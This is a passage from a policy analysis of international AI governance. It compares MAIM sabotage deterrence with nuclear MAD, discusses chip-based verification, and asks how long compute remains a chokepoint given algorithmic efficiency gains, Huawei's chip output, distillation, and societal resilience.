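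Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that talks and agreed steps of escalation would reduce the danger. This seems right but incomplete. They also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But everyone would notice if the US power grid failed, whereas a rival might cross a vague line inside a data centre without anyone outside knowing.

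MIRI would move the red line to something easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A state could then act long before a project became dangerous, but enforcing that line would also block or delay many useful applications of AI. This would make deterrence depend more on hardware. A threat to bomb a chip factory for producing too much might also be harder to believe than a threat to stop an imminent superintelligence.

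Sabotage also has to do enough damage to deter. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips on a 90-day training run and left the rest working normally, the run would take 101 days, and disabling half would double the time. Delays like these may not discourage a government that expects to dominate the world.

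Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because frontier AI relies on huge, visible data centres and a fragile supply chain. They want MAIM to hold back the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can set up a better system of verification.

### The nuclear analogy

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features they think made MAD effective and look for each in AI. The last column below is about whether sabotage before an attack, rather than retaliation after one, would need the same feature.

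| Feature of MAD | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Does preventive sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | Yes, at least roughly |
| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Missing, since AI projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Yes, the project has to be visible |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing | No |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Unclear | No, if the sabotage comes first |
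| Retaliation that is very likely to succeed | Unclear | The sabotage itself has to work |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | No, and the risk is a further reason for sabotage |
| A shared understanding of the rules | Missing so far | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They say MAIM is about preemption, so it doesn't need retaliation or certainty about who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

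This reply answers several of the objections but gives up the most reassuring part of the comparison with MAD. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM reverses this by requiring both sides to stay ready to strike first. The comparison with Iran also has a weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American data centre was too dangerous, and the United States would know this.

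Nuclear history suggests that rivals might agree to stay vulnerable. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences because they could have undermined deterrence. Under MAIM, states would similarly avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a race.

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to promise not to attack China's AI projects while hiding, dispersing and defending its own, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, which would give states less reason to panic. If he is right, resilience looks like the safer policy. But hidden and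 dispersed chips are the hardest to verify, so following this advice would make it harder for a country to join a treaty later.

A treaty that required states to declare their data centres would also give their adversaries a list of targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

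### Who goes first

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line it can't monitor, and it needs the inspections to monitor that line. It could threaten something it can already see, such as unrelated factories, but that would be closer to blackmail than to preventing a dangerous project.

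Treaties that rely on special chips have a similar problem. The chips would let states check each other, but those same states first have to require them. Governments that plan to cheat have good reason to delay, and even those that plan to comply have little reason to pay for the chips unless their rivals do too. Aguirre recognises part of this difficulty. In his plan, the United States and China each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and verification then assures each that the other hasn't changed its mind.

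Export conditions are a partial solution, because the United States designs most of the chips and can require new functions in the ones it exports. But China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, and the United States would probably not accept a signed report from a Huawei chip as proof that China was keeping a treaty. Each side would want to examine the other's hardware or attach devices that both had vetted.

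Developing such devices doesn't require a treaty. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on the sealed FlexHEG design, about the launch price of 120 H100s. A government could spend many times that and publish the designs without restricting its own companies. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will adopt verification quickly without a strong reason, and think deterrence is the most realistic way to give them one.

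A crisis might also give states a reason to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival states cooperated fairly quickly. But governments that waited for a crisis before starting work on new chips would still need years to design them and replace the old ones. In the meantime, the treaty would depend on inspectors, whistleblowers, spies and whatever sensors engineers could fit to existing data centres.

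## How far compute remains a chokepoint

Governments that spend years developing verification equipment are betting that compute will still be a chokepoint when the equipment is ready. Counting chips is useful only while a dangerous project needs many of them and has few places to get them. An input is a chokepoint if few suppliers make it, buyers have no close substitute, and a buyer who loses access needs years to replace it.

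AI chips clearly meet the first condition, because they depend on TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers. The other two conditions are harder to judge, because a developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips may be able to use another maker's chips or do the same work with fewer chips. How well either option works depends on whether the developer wants to build the best model or only match one that already exists.

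### The same ability from fewer chips

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations that a given level of ability requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. For the licensed run described earlier, two years of such progress gives:

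32,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 3,600 chips

These chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts instead of 41. According to the same paper, the price of a given amount of computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the chips would cost about $72 million instead of $1.1 billion. The project would also be harder to find because the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing. If that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the past year, the run's share of it would fall from about one part in 600 to one in 38,000.

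Threefold is one of many published estimates of how fast compute needs fall. The lowest, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a total reduction of about 2.6× between 2012 and 2023, counting only improvements that help equally at any scale of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, and the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10×. The highest central estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16× or 60×, depending on how it averages the results.

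| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the rate covers | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | Only gains that don't depend on scale | 27,000 |
| 2× to 6× | Algorithmic efficiency | 8,000 to 890 |
| 3× | The main phase of training, 2012–2023 | 3,600 |
| 10× | All training, including later stages | 320 |
| 16× to 60× | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 125 to 9 |

The nine chips in the last row are hard to take literally. If the developer kept the usual proportion of data to weights, a run that small would train a model with about 17 billion weights instead of a trillion. The estimate implies that the small model would match the large one on benchmarks, but developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. The method is also very sensitive to a few data points. Epoch AI mentions that the method has occasionally produced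 rates like 30,000× a year. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

The lowest rate is probably too low, since it leaves out better training data and the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to reason. As a simple check, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about as much compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. So "several times a year" seems a fair summary, though the rate is too uncertain for a treaty to rely on a precise figure.

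### Why a limit slows the leaders more than the followers

The lowest rate is so low because it leaves out a few improvements that help large projects much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such improvements in experiments with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They changed one component at a time and measured how this changed the compute needed to reach the same error rate. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They then compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6× at 10^15 operations to 26× at 3 × 10^16.

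Two changes of this kind account for 88% of the gains up to 2023, according to the reconstruction. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figure depends on extending a trend to about 100,000 times the scale tested. Epoch AI considers the result suggestive but the extrapolation very bold.

Now suppose that the leading developers train at 10^26 operations and that governments fix a limit there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that continued without a limit, and algorithms improved threefold a year in either case, then after two years the leaders' training runs would be worth, in today's operations:

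without a limit: 10^26 × (5 × 3)² = 2.3 × 10^28

with a limit: 10^26 × 3² = 9 × 10^26

The limit would hold leading developers to a twenty-fifth of the compute they would otherwise have had. Meanwhile, a developer with 3,600 chips could match a model that now takes 32,000, using about 10^25 operations, well below the limit. A fixed limit can therefore restrain leading developers without keeping any particular capability out of reach.

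If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a limit on compute would also slow the leaders' progress on algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that efficiency would have appeared to improve much less in the past if computing budgets had stayed flat. Followers' progress would also slow somewhat, but later, because they copy much of what the leaders discover.

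To keep today's AI capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the compute limit as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four. Each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, expects this approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

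### Other ways past a training limit

A developer can spread a training run over many sites. If 32 sites had 1,000 chips each, every site would draw about 1.3 megawatts, far too little for outsiders to find it easily. But the developer would still need to obtain at least 32,000 chips, and probably more, because slow links between sites leave the chips idle some of the time. Distributed training therefore weakens building inspections much more than it weakens controls on chip supply.

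Barnett reports that both leading companies and smaller groups published more efficient methods for such training in 2026, but gives no figure for how large a run these methods could support. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller clusters. Either would bring inspectors into more buildings unrelated to frontier AI.

A model can also gain ability while it runs, by working longer on a problem or as a team of many copies. A limit on training doesn't cover these gains. But chips may then matter more, because the extra work needs them too. If one copy needs three dozen chips, a project that runs 1,000 copies at once needs 36,000, more than the training run used. Such a project would be about as visible as the training run if regulators were looking for it.

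The number of chips is becoming a poorer guide to how much work AI agents can do on them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling 5× to 10× a year, with better algorithms responsible for about 3× of that.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can save most of the compute needed for training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for the licensed run, 960 chips could replace 32,000. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, but distillation may explain some of the very high rates for catching up. It does little for a developer who wants to lead,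 because somebody has to train the teacher first. A register of chips would not reveal distillation, but the company that runs the teacher is much better placed to notice an account that asks for millions of answers.

Anyone who downloads openly released weights can use the model without training it. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even a developer who wanted to delete an unreleased model could not prove to a rival state that no copies remained, because ordinary training creates many copies on many chips.

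### How good a substitute Chinese chips are

For a country that wants to lead, Chinese chips are a poor substitute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. The longer report from Epoch AI gives the details:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
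| Equivalent in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's tightest constraint is memory. Much of its output so far has relied on foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China is unlikely to produce its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines before 2030.

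Software is another weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips as long as they can get them. It adds that they could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that increasing production a hundredfold by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of nearly 4% for 2026, though both put Huawei far behind. The Council also calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. China's shortage therefore depends partly on Washington's export decisions, which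 can be reversed.

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, illustrates the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate each building's power from the size and number of its cooling units, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which they rank as the world's largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

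But on paper, even the bottom of that range is more than the licensed run needs. Horinger could complete the run in about five weeks, and Huawei's whole output for 2026 could support 27 such runs at once. Chips are still a chokepoint for a Chinese developer that wants to outdo the largest American projects, but no longer for one that wants to train a model with 10^26 operations.

Chinese developers are also learning to use the chips they have. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models and are beginning to power training. Running models is easier than training them, because a company can divide the work among many separate groups of chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines an announcement by Meituan, a Chinese technology company, that it trained a model with a trillion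 weights on 50,000 domestic chips. If these were as fast as the Ascend 910C, the chip that fills most of Horinger, they would equal about 38,000 H100s.

Other countries can't yet count on Huawei, the main rival supplier, for AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has shelved its plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeds supply. Ball's worry that built-in controls would drive users to rival hardware is therefore less pressing for now, but it would become more serious if Chinese memory production grew as planned.

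### Whether more layers would help

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that policymakers rely too much on chips as a chokepoint. Its case rests partly on smuggling, but more on efficiency. It says that DeepSeek built highly competitive models without the most advanced chips by using better memory management and synthetic data. It also argues that getting AI into wide use quickly now matters as much as having the best model. It therefore concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

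The example of DeepSeek shows only that a shortage of chips didn't prevent one company from building strong models. We don't know from this example what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

As a remedy, it proposes several layers of defence: compute thresholds for training, restrictions on who can run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. None of these requires new chip functions. A cloud company can enforce the last two with software and customer records, much as Anthropic could withdraw its own models in June.

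But all three controls depend on who has the hardware. An American start-up that rents its chips and uses another company's model would face all three. A Chinese developer with its own model and its own Huawei chips would face none unless its own government imposed them. The same goes for a small group that runs a published model on a few dozen chips it owns. Adding more controls of the same kind achieves little against either, because anyone who owns the chips can avoid them all. The proposal works best where the user already depends on a company that will cooperate.

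Chatham House warns that the controls will last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. It wants like-minded states to share the system and build some infrastructure of their own. That would make the controls less vulnerable to a policy change in one country, but it wouldn't extend them to people outside the system.

### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, to "become central". Resilience means society's ability to withstand or recover from harm even when somebody has a dangerous model. For example, a DNA synthesis company can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence whether its customer used 32,000 chips or nine to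 design it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposed adaptation as a complement to the many approaches to AI risk that tried to change how developers build and release harmful capabilities. *Preparing for Launch*, from the think tank IFP, accepts the criticism that licensing every model above a compute threshold is brittle, but warns that misuse could still do real harm soon.

Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make institutions slow to adopt AI where safety is at stake, which leaves time to prepare. The argument is weaker for deliberate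 misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a hospital's approval and can tolerate a tool that often fails.

People who want hardware controls can reply that some harms are too large to absorb, and that controls are easiest to build now. Barnett makes this case. Chip production is still concentrated, and most computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Once chips have spread widely, nobody can easily collect them again. Nobody can tell in advance, either, when governments will have lost the ability to restrain AI, so Barnett advises them to act before the evidence is clear:

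- Locate existing stocks of chips, and require new ones to prove where they are in order to work.
- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification later.
- Encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Pay for research on ways to tell training from other work.

Barnett argues that these steps would impose a relatively small burden today and would not commit anyone to halting AI. Others might not consider the burden small. A country that already worries about foreign operators will not welcome advice to rent from them, and a chip that stops working when it can't prove its location is much like the off-switch that Nvidia's customers fear.

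The full system that Barnett describes also goes well beyond hardware. To sustain restraint for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict research that makes training more efficient or easier to distribute. They might do this partly by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Barnett concedes that this would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves. Kapoor and his co-authors report that in their first tests AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

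How long hardware limits could keep a group from gaining an AI ability depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. A group that can afford 320 H100s (about $11 million at the launch price) might want an ability that takes 32,000 today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the group will have the ability in a little over four years. The wait would be two years at tenfold, about 14 months at sixtyfold, and more than 50 years at the lowest published rate.

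By Ansari's figures, the on-chip mechanisms for a treaty would not be widespread before mid-2032. By then, if efficiency improves threefold a year, the licensed run would need only about 76 chips, or ten servers. The mechanisms could still restrain the largest projects of the 2030s, but society would need other defences against whatever a model trained with 10^26 operations can do today.
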